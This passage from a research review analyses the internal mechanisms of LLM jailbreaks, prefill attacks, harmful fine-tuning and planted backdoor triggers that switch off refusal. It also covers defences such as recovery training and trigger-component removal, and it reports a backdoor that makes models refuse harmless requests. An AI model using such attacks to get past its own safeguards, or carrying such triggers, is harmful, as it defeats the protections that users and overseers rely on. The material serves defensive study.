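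The benign prompts are a poor baseline for detecting suppression. A question about cooking gives a model no reason to activate features for harmful requests or refusal, so there was little safety activity for an attack to suppress. Suppose a refusal feature reads 0 for the cooking question, 10 for a plain harmful request and 2 under a jailbreak. The jailbreak has cut the feature's activity by 80% relative to the plain harmful request, but Wagle and colleagues' measure would not count the feature as suppressed, because its activity is still higher than for the cooking question. With this measure, they found no suppressed features of any kind in 23 of the 30 pairs. Testing for suppression requires a comparison with the same harmful request asked plainly.

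The rerouting measure has a similar weakness. It records how much the benign prompt's paths changed, but not where the computation went instead. A path scores 1 whether it vanishes or doubles in weight, and neither result shows that a new route exists, let alone one that avoids the components that produce refusal.

The correlation also depends heavily on one type of attack. All four successes were among 11 prompts that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. The other 19 attempts, which mostly told the model to ignore its rules or play a character, all failed. Among the 11, the four successes had rerouting scores of at least 0.88 and the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. However, the researchers found this separation after seeing the results, and the group is very small.

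Even the number of successes is a little uncertain. The researchers generated only ten tokens of each answer. One answer they counted as a success begins by calling the model responsible and ethical, a common way to open a refusal, though they say longer versions go on to give technical content. With only four successes, reclassifying one could change the correlation considerably.

Wagle and colleagues then tried to restore refusal in the four successful attacks by setting to zero the three most active features that had newly appeared in each. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks spread their effects over many features, and they note that the three features made up only about 15% of the newly appeared activity. But the test removed new features without restoring any old ones. If the attacks had worked by depriving the refusal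 mechanism of input, removing unrelated features would also have failed to restore refusal.

An appendix adds a larger sample of 500 pairs of benign and harmful prompts, in which 42 attacks succeeded. The two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics, so their graphs had almost no features in common. With no shared paths to compare, the rerouting score was exactly zero for all 500 pairs, whether or not the attack succeeded. Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects a limit of the measure and say nothing can be concluded from it about how attacks work.

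In the appendix, the suppression count rose from an average of 2.8 features per pair to 714 on the same model. It rose because the topics were further apart, not because the attacks had become better at suppressing safety features. The count therefore mostly measures how much two prompts differ in subject.

The graphs may also have missed the refusal mechanism. They covered at most the first ten of Llama 2's 32 layers, and their features described only the MLPs. Without error nodes, the replacement model's predictions were almost unrelated to the real model's. Wagle and colleagues rightly present this as a reason to include error nodes, but it also means that much of the computation lay in those nodes, which nobody can interpret.

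### Refusal and affirmation heads under seven attacks

He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, used a more suitable comparison. They did not build attribution graphs. Instead, they measured how much each attention head and MLP directly favours a refusal, in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven jailbreaks, and compared the results with plain harmful requests. Their score for a component is

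refusal score = its contribution to a refusal word − its contribution to an affirmative word

with "Sorry" and "Sure" as the two words in Llama 2 7B. In that model, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests and a head in layer 26 contributed most to answering harmless ones. Both lie far beyond the layers that Wagle and colleagues graphed in the same model.

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks weaken refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones. Their readings for Llama 2 7B are more varied than that. They scaled each head so that 1 is its average on the prompts that normally activate it:

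| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |

ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception, which wrap the request in another task or a story, fit the conclusion well. (The paper's text gives DeepInception's refusal reading as 0.9997, apparently a misprint for the 0.0997 in its table.) AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which repeatedly alter prompt templates and keep the versions that work best, weaken the refusal head but hardly change the affirmation head. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at full strength and activate the affirmation head as much as a harmless request does.

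The same attack can also affect another model differently. GPTFuzz left the refusal head at its full reading in Vicuna 7B, while GCG lowered it to 0.73 in Vicuna 13B. The affirmation head was more active than for plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of model and attack, though sometimes only slightly. In eight of them, the refusal head kept at least 98% of its usual reading. The attacks therefore strengthened the push towards compliance more consistently than they weakened the refusal head.

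On these readings, GCG in Llama 2 7B resembles the bypass in the toy model. He et al. translated the model's state at each layer into the words it favoured. In a GCG example, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the top five words, and affirmative words came to rank above refusal words in the last few layers, as they would if two routes were competing.

This seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues, who found that a GCG suffix greatly weakened the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. But the two studies used different models and measurements. The refusal direction combines contributions from many components, whereas He and colleagues measured one late head, which could stay active while others weaken. Yin and colleagues found this mixture of weakened and persistent heads in Llama 2 7B. An intact reading in one head is therefore not enough to show that an attack bypasses refusal. A useful next test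 would be to silence the affirmation head during a GCG attack. If that head's push towards compliance decides the outcome, refusal should return.

PAIR produces the same head readings as GCG but may need a different explanation. In He and colleagues' PAIR example, refusal words remained likely up to the last layer and no affirmative words appeared, so the model was apparently about to refuse. *HARC* also found an active refusal signal under PAIR in a different Llama model, so the finding may be fairly reliable. However, an active signal is unsurprising if the answer opens with a refusal.

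The refusal score also doesn't distinguish between promoting refusal and opposing compliance. In *NeuroBreak*, which presents a tool for examining individual neurons, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that He and colleagues reduce each component to this single number. A head that adds 3 to "Sorry" and 2 to "Sure" scores 1, and so does a head that adds nothing to "Sorry" and subtracts 1 from "Sure". The first promotes refusal and the second only opposes compliance, so a fall in the score could reflect a change in either.

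He and colleagues report one more result in support of a common mechanism. They trained classifiers, known as probes, to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones by the model's internal state. The more a jailbreak looked harmless to a probe, the larger was

shift = affirmation reading − refusal reading

with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some of this agreement was likely from the start, because the researchers used the probe's own direction to choose the words for the refusal score. The shift also combines both effects, so it can't show which one matters. A value of zero could mean that both heads are fully active or that neither is.

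Prompts that the model first refused and then answered did not fit this pattern. For the same shift in the two heads, they scored as more harmful on the probe than prompts that the model answered directly. He and colleagues tracked one such answer, produced by AutoDAN, word by word. The refusal head was active during the opening apology, then its activity faded and the model began to answer. Measuring before the first word would have shown a working refusal signal, even though the jailbreak later succeeded.

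## Why the first words of an answer matter so much

The opening of an answer usually determines whether the rest refuses or complies, though an answer that opens with an apology and then complies, like the AutoDAN example above, seems to be an exception. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training relies on this tendency, because it mainly changes the first few tokens and the rest of the answer follows from them. They call the result shallow safety alignment.

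### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, the versions that had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran the same text through both models. At each token of the answer, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

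KL at position k = sum over all tokens of P(chat) × log(P(chat) / P(base))

P(chat) and P(base) are the probabilities that the two models assign to a token, given the request and the answer so far. The divergence is zero when the models assign the same probabilities.

Suppose a harmful answer consists of two tokens, "Sure" and "here", and only two tokens are possible at each position. At the first position, the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the base model does the reverse. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. After "Sure", the chat model gives "here" 0.9 and "but" 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.95 and 0.05, so the divergence is only 0.02. Safety training has made "Sure" unlikely but has barely changed what comes after it.

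In the real models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later. Some of this may be unrelated to safety, because fine-tuning also teaches a base model to reply as an assistant, so changing the opening words is a better test.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, and four other refusal openings reduced it to between 5% and 16%. The base model had no safety training, but it had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

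Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the chat model. Its rate of harmful answers was near zero without one, 42.1% when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when they supplied 40. The other 43% of answers were harmless even after 40 harmful tokens, so safety training may have had some effect beyond the first words. However, even the base model answered only 68.6% of the requests harmfully without any opening.

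Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested more than 20 prefill strategies in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found that prefill attacks work against all the major current open-weight models, although some reasoning models resist the generic versions.

Shallow alignment would also explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a training objective that strongly limited changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly limited changes for later ones. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary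 fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than the measured changes in predictions, because protecting the first tokens preserved most of the model's safety.

### Why training takes the shortcut

The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by eliminating harmful openings, even if the model would always continue harmfully after one. Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training methods provide little incentive to change how the model continues after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful content and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own answers, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

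Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how much each token contributes to training. If a model gives a token probability p, training on that token raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, then 1 − p is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the model may give the next word a probability of 0.99, which makes 1 − p only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that the training signal from later tokens shrinks towards zero as the base model becomes certain of them.

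Real base models are less certain than that. On 256 example refusals, the average probability that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but the researchers describe typical values of around 0.5. At that level, training still pushes substantially on later tokens. The theory explains why training affects early tokens more, but not why it would leave later ones almost unchanged.

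*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason. An early token influences every later prediction, so the weights that affect it receive training signals from many positions, while a later token contributes mainly through its own prediction. This could strengthen training's bias towards early tokens even when later ones are hard to predict.

### Is a prefilled answer a bypass?

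A prefilled opening comes after both the request and the assistant-start tokens, so it can't change the model's internal states at either. The refusal signal at those positions is exactly as strong as it is without the opening. This makes prefill attacks the clearest candidates for a bypass. But the model chooses its next word from the state at the last token of the opening, and the refusal signal might not reach that position.

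Kwon tried to measure this in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The reading along the harm direction at the start of the answer was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but an innocuous opening introducing a fun fact lowered it to −0.82. The reading therefore depends heavily on the words at that position, and Kwon treats it only as an illustration. A better measurement would give harmful and harmless requests the same opening and compare them at its last token, much as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play. A contrast that stayed at full strength would support a bypass, while a weaker one might mean that the later positions are missing input.

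To test how the opening keeps the model complying, Kwon also prevented the early tokens of the answer from attending to the opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt left refusals at 1% and harmful content at 50%.

This could mean that the opening had been inhibiting refusal, so Kwon repeated the test on the base model. Blocking attention to the opening lowered the base model's harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A base model has no trained refusal to inhibit, so the opening must directly make harmful text more likely to follow. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through ordinary next-word prediction. In terms of the toy model, the attack raises the score for complying.

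Safety training does affect what happens when that encouragement disappears. In the chat model, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal words as in the base model. This is consistent with a refusal that was available but outweighed. As with adversarial suffixes, it doesn't completely rule out that refusal lacked input, because the blocked attention can shift to the request. Refusal also recovered only partially, and it did not clearly return in a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

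A weaker opening gave further evidence of competition. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. The harm reading predicted which ones it refused with a score of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model tended to refuse the requests it represented as more harmful.

Whether the model refuses depends on more than the first token. Adding the harm direction to the opening and roughly the next seven tokens brought refusals back to 42%, as much as adding it throughout the answer. Adding it only to the second half, even at double strength, brought them to 6%. Kwon then calculated the average difference between the model's states when it refuses and when the attack makes it comply. Adding this difference early in the answer restored refusal on 74% of new harmful requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless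 requests rose only from 12% to 18%, so this edit was much more selective than the replacement that made the model refuse everything.

### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the attention heads behind this competition. They studied a related attack on Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, in which the prompt encourages the model to continue existing text instead of starting its own answer. They copied head outputs between runs with and without the attack to find the heads that mattered, then silenced these heads one at a time. Silencing some of them, which they called safety heads, made the attack succeed more often, while silencing others, the continuation heads, made it succeed less often.

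Multiplying the output of three heads from either group by five had large effects on the attack success rate in Llama 2:

| Set of harmful requests | No change | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 92% |

The outcome therefore depends on the balance between the two groups of heads. The names could be misleading, since a continuation head might work by subtracting from refusal. A fivefold increase is also far outside the heads' normal range, so the results show more about what these heads can do than about what the attack does to them.

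The safety heads have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues gave both models a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which a model that recognises harm should reply with an agreeable word. Silencing the safety heads in Llama 2 lowered the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads help it recognise harm. Silencing them in Qwen made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Qwen's safety heads seem to promote refusal words even when those are the wrong answer, as the refusal direction did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

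### Training a model to turn back

If prefill attacks succeed because safety training is shallow, deeper training should stop them. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained it to give the refusal immediately half the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. These mid-answer refusals read unnaturally, but they covered situations that ordinary training leaves out. They also trained the model on its own answers to harmless requests to preserve its usefulness.

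| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The sampling attack changes how randomly the model picks tokens, which sometimes produces an opening other than a refusal. Recovery training also increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens, as intended. On a general helpfulness test, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

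Prefill attacks almost stopped working, which is good evidence for the thesis. GCG suffixes lost less of their effectiveness, although GCG usually aims to make an agreeable opening more likely. This may be because a suffix stays in the context and can keep weakening the refusal signal while the model writes. Harmful fine-tuning could also still undo the model's safety.

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is only part of the problem. They found that inserting a short harmful passage into an otherwise safe refusal could redirect the model to a harmful answer, even after a long refusal opening. The first words matter because the model tends to continue in the direction the text has taken, but later words can change that direction. Lyu and colleagues propose training models to recover from harmful passages anywhere in the answer.

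### A harm signal deep in the answer

Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful part of an answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began models' answers with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% after only 100 tokens.

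The researchers then inserted the assistant-start tokens into the middle of the answer, as if the assistant's turn were beginning again. Many models now refused, and Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Across several families of models, simple classifiers using the model's internal state at these tokens separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Classifiers using the state at the last token of the answer were consistently less accurate.

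Zhang and colleagues turned this into a defence that inserts the tokens at intervals and stops the answer if the classifier detects harm. It stopped nearly 100% of the prefilled answers at every length they tested. It also cut the average success rate of attacks such as GCG and PAIR from over 50% to below 3%, and rarely interrupted answers to harmless requests.

This harm signal may differ from the one the model formed while reading the request. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart immediately after the prompt but became easier to distinguish as the answer grew longer. By then, the model's own harmful text provided evidence. *HARC* found that harm signals return at the answer's tokens, so inserting the assistant-start tokens may make an existing signal easier to read.

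The refusals are harder to attribute to one mechanism. The inserted tokens may give the refusal components access to evidence that they don't normally use in the middle of an answer, which would mean they originally failed because they lacked input. But the tokens also interrupt the sentence, which removes some of the pressure to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku's delayed refusal at a sentence break was ambiguous in the same way. An experiment could separate the two effects by inserting a different interruption, such as a paragraph break, and comparing both the harm reading and the refusals.

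In some models, the inserted tokens exposed the harm signal without restoring its link to refusal. In a DeepSeek model, for example, the classifier stayed close to 100%, but the model refused much less reliably.

### Putting a decision before the answer

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the influence of early tokens instead of trying to reduce it. Their models first write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. One version's reward depended on whether its decision matched the known nature of the conversation. The other's reward came from a separate model that judged the reply, and this version could also decide to redirect the user safely.

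| Model and measure | Original | Decision reward | Reply reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe answers | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, safe answers | 46.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmless requests refused | 7.2% | 26.4% | 16.8% |

The safety figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the refusal figures come from a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Asking the untrained models to use the new format raised safety only to between 60.5% and 71.8%, so training contributed much of the gain. Removing the decision was more damaging than removing the assessment. Without the decision, the trained Llama model did worse than the original model on human-written attacks.

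Ma and colleagues tested whether the decision controls the reply by replacing the model's decision with one they chose. Forcing a decision to refuse made every reply safe, even in models with no training in the format. Forcing a decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer. Training had therefore changed the trained models' replies as well as their decisions.

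The method gave limited protection after the decision. The researchers forced a decision to refuse, then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the safety in the untrained models. Protection faded more gradually in the trained Llama model, but training made little difference to Qwen3 when the harmful opening was longer. The method makes safety depend mainly on the decision tokens instead of the first tokens of the reply, and an attacker who can write text after the decision can still bypass the protection.

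### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can affect whether they refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They generated five passages of reasoning for each request and five answers from each passage. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same reasoning, so the outcome was not fixed before the reasoning began.

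The researchers then looked at 32 requests for which the outcome depended strongly on the model's reasoning. They kept the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, regenerating the rest each time. In a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, an opening that described someone asking for help led to refusal every time, while a similar opening that treated the question as the model's own problem nearly always led to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose safety training included reasoning about policies, the outcome was determined more gradually. Because the requests were selected for their unusual sensitivity to the reasoning, they don't show how often a first sentence determines the outcome in general.

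Removing a refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original values. Refusal in these models therefore seems harder to separate from their other abilities.

A model can also detect harm throughout its reasoning and still comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* used a classifier to estimate, at every token, how likely the model was to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, this estimate rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close it. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and increased refusals, so its content seems to contribute to the failure.

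The high score may partly reflect the model's recognition of harm, because the researchers trained the classifier on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary requests that were answered. The original refusal direction has the same ambiguity. If the classifier mainly detected harm, the model may never have been close to refusing. The models also failed on plain harmful requests, so the drop did not require a jailbreak.

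The study's Refusal Suppression Heads provide more direct evidence of active inhibition. The researchers identified them by passing each head's output through the classifier individually. Silencing 3% of the heads cut attack success to below 10%. But as with He and colleagues' refusal score, a head that promotes answering would look the same as one that subtracts from refusal.

The researchers repaired the failure by fine-tuning two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used only the 700 examples in which the refusal score dropped most. On JailbreakBench, attack success fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama version and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen version. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples lowered it to 2.5% and 1.0%. The small amount of training needed is consistent with models that already recognise harm but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal.

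## Backdoor triggers that turn off refusal

A jailbreak prompt can only use the connections a model already has. Planting a backdoor changes the model's weights, so it can create a new connection, such as an attention head that detects the trigger and pushes the model towards answering. This makes a true bypass more plausible for a backdoor than for a jailbreak.

It is still only one possibility, because training reinforces any change that produces the planted answer. In the toy model, a backdoor could subtract 1.2 from the refusal score or add 1 to the compliance score, and the model would comply either way. The connection that training adds may also feed into components the model already had. For triggers that make a model switch language, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the attention heads involved overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output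 language.

### Backdoors with no refusal to suppress

Many backdoor experiments do not involve refusal. The trigger makes the model mislabel a news story, repeat a fixed sentence or write insecure code, but the model would have answered the request without the trigger. These experiments can show how a model detects a trigger, but not how a trigger turns off refusal. Other backdoors make the model refuse harmless requests.

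Researchers often report results for different kinds of backdoor together, using "attack success rate" for the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. A method that removes backdoors well on average may therefore work well against those that make a model mislabel news and poorly against those that make it comply with harmful requests.

### A trigger in the earlier conversation

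Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, measured the refusal signal in a backdoored Llama 2 7B. The trigger was an ordinary word in the model's own earlier reply, so the user's harmful request was the same with and without it. With the word present, the model gave unsafe answers 94% to 99% of the time, depending on how much of the training data carried the backdoor. After an ordinary first exchange, it still refused 96% to 98% of harmful requests, so the backdoor had left a working refusal mechanism in place.

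The researchers calculated a refusal direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They built 100 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair ended in the same harmful request and differed by one word in the earlier reply. In the final layer, at the last token before the answer, the average reading along the refusal direction was 71.04 without the trigger and 67.89 with it. The reading was lower with the trigger in 95 of the 100 pairs.

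The fall is consistent, but it is only 3.15, or about 4% of the original reading. How much that matters depends on the reading for harmless requests, which the researchers do not report. If that reading is about 67, the trigger moves harmful requests most of the way to the harmless level. If it is about 20, the refusal signal is nearly intact and something else probably explains the change in behaviour.

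It is also unclear how much of the fall comes from the backdoor, since changing a word could shift the reading in any model. Running the same pairs through the model from before the backdoor training would settle this:

effect of the backdoor = fall in the backdoored model − fall in the original model

If the original model's reading fell by 2, for example, the backdoor would account for only 1.15 of the 3.15 drop. Zhang and colleagues do not report this control.

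The reading also comes from the final layer, so, as with role-play, the fall may only reflect that the model is about to comply. The result is a correlation, although the researchers describe it as direct proof that the trigger suppresses refusal. They did not change the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They also did not generate answers in this experiment, so they could not check whether larger falls went with more compliance.

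One test would be to subtract 3.15 along the refusal direction in conversations without the trigger. If the model still refused, a shift of that size could not explain the backdoor by itself. A second test would be to measure the harm signal at the end of the request. Because this trigger comes before the request, it could change how the model represents the request, which an adversarial suffix cannot do because it comes afterward.

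### Removing the components that respond to the trigger

Few causal studies have examined backdoors that remove refusal. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, planted one in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and looked for the attention heads behind it. They averaged each head's output over prompts with the trigger, then inserted that average into runs without the trigger, one head at a time. They scored the head by

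effect = p(planted answer, head replaced) − p(planted answer, head unchanged)

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, p is the square root of 0.04, or 0.2. If replacing a head raises the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.45, p becomes 0.3 and the head scores 0.1.

The researchers then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero while the trigger was present. The attack success rates were:

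| Heads silenced | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 73.4% |
| 8 | 11.7% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 66.8% |
| 32 | 3.5% | 54.3% |

An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Nonsense would have counted as a success, so the fall in the attack success rate on Llama 2 means that refusal phrases returned. The backdoor in that model depended on these heads, about 3% of the total.

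This is some evidence against the simplest missing-input account, in which the trigger only draws the refusal heads' attention away from the request. If that were all it did, silencing heads would not restore the refusal heads' input. The silenced heads were more likely writing something that opposed refusal or favoured an answer. However, silencing an early head can also change where later heads attend, which could restore the missing input. The researchers also did not check whether the edited model had started to refuse harmless requests.

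The weaker result in Qwen may reflect redundancy. A head can promote the planted answer when its output is inserted, even if the backdoor doesn't depend on that head. If many heads carry the same information, removing 32 of them may leave enough for the backdoor to work. The backdoor could also run partly through the MLPs, which this method did not alter.

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads to make a "backdoor vector". Subtracting it from Llama 2's internal state at the best layer cut attack success from 75.8% to 0.4%, while vectors built from random heads left it at 71.4%. Adding it when the prompt had no trigger raised success from zero to 85.2%, compared with 6.7% for random heads. The effects in Qwen were again smaller, with success falling to 55.9% after subtraction and rising to 26.6% after addition. The addition results are harder to interpret than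 the subtraction results, because a damaged answer with no refusal phrase counts as a successful jailbreak.

A later study searched the whole network. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, gave every neuron in the attention layers and MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B a switch, then trained the switches to minimise

loss = change in answers without the trigger + difference between triggered and normal answers + penalty for switching neurons off

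Here "neuron" means any single output of a weight matrix. Switching off 0.13% of the neurons cut the success rate of a refusal-removing backdoor from 90.6% to 5.5% in Llama and from 85.6% to 6.3% in Qwen. The answers to triggered prompts again closely matched the normal ones. On a different set of harmful requests, the backdoor's success rate in Llama fell from 96.1% to 5.5%. The repaired Llama model still solved 70.9% of a set of mathematics problems, down from 72.6%, so it had not begun to refuse everything.

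The mathematics score is an important check because attack success can also fall when the model stops working. This happened in one failed version of the search, applied to a different backdoor, where attack success and the mathematics score were both zero.

This kind of search can find neurons whose removal restores refusal even if those neurons are not where the backdoor operates. Its objective rewards normal answers to triggered prompts, and the normal answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Choosing which neurons to switch off is a form of training, so it could strengthen refusal in some other way. Switching off the same neurons in the model from before the backdoor training would help show whether the search removed something the backdoor added.

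*SafeSeek* also reports a separate set of components that refusal depends on. Removing 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of MLP neurons from the ordinary Llama raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. The study does not test how the backdoor's neurons affect these components. That connection matters most for determining whether the backdoor suppresses refusal or bypasses it.

Neither study tracked the refusal direction during its repairs, so it is unclear whether the components they silenced inhibit refusal or promote a competing answer. A simple first step would be to compare the backdoor vector with the refusal direction. If the vector pointed strongly against refusal, that would suggest the components inhibit it.

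### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether backdoors with different triggers and behaviours use the same internal features. They ran triggered prompts through a backdoored Qwen3 8B and its original version, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity differed most:

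shift = mean(activity in the backdoored model − activity in the original model)

One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, another made it repeat a threatening sentence, and a third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten most shifted for at least two of these backdoors. The dictionary contains about 65,000 features, so this much overlap is very unlikely to be chance.

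However, the overlap could be an effect of fine-tuning in general. The three backdoors came from similar fine-tuning of the same model, and fine-tuning on harmless examples might shift some of the same features. The researchers report no comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless examples, so the evidence that these features matter to backdoors comes mainly from steering.

They suppressed each feature on prompts with the trigger and amplified it on prompts without one. They also tried this on four backdoors that they had not used to choose the features. The table shows the best result from any single feature:

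| Backdoor | Fall in success when suppressed | Success without trigger when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 98% | 72% |
| Repeats a threatening sentence | 100% | 98% |
| Locks behind a password | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
| Gives harmful advice for one country | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Mislabels sentiment, by direct weight editing | 42% | 30% |

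The password lock works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal answers. Amplifying a feature therefore unlocked the model without the password, and suppressing features had no effect.

No single feature controlled every backdoor, so "shared" describes these results only loosely. The feature that did most to stop the sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning barely affected the one that repeats a sentence. None of the five features reliably controlled another backdoor, in which the model had learned to associate a particular year with Israel. The features that did control it were specific to that subject.

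One of the five shared features behaves partly like an inhibitor of refusal. Suppressing it cut the success of the harmful-request backdoor by 98%, and amplifying it without the trigger produced harmful answers 58% of the time. Amplifying it also unlocked the password-locked model every time, while suppressing it did not affect the backdoor that causes refusals. But amplifying it also made the model mislabel sentiment, a task that involves no refusal, on 89% of prompts. The feature must therefore do something more general, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model between modes of behaviour.

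The steering results also do not show that refusal came back. The researchers used a safety classifier to count harmful answers, so if suppressing a feature had made the model write harmless nonsense, that would have counted as a repair. *Backdoor Attribution* checks answers against a list of refusal phrases, so it has the opposite weakness of counting nonsense as a successful attack. A future experiment could avoid both problems by counting refusals, harmful answers and all other answers separately.

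The researchers also tried to stop backdoors from forming by using Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which removes the shared features' directions from the model's internal states during training so that the training cannot rely on them. In Qwen3 8B, this reduced the harmful-request backdoor's attack success from 95% under ordinary fine-tuning to 3%, and the country backdoor's from 89% to 2%. General knowledge scores in five other models were similar under both methods. But in Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor's attack success fell only from 32% to 29%.

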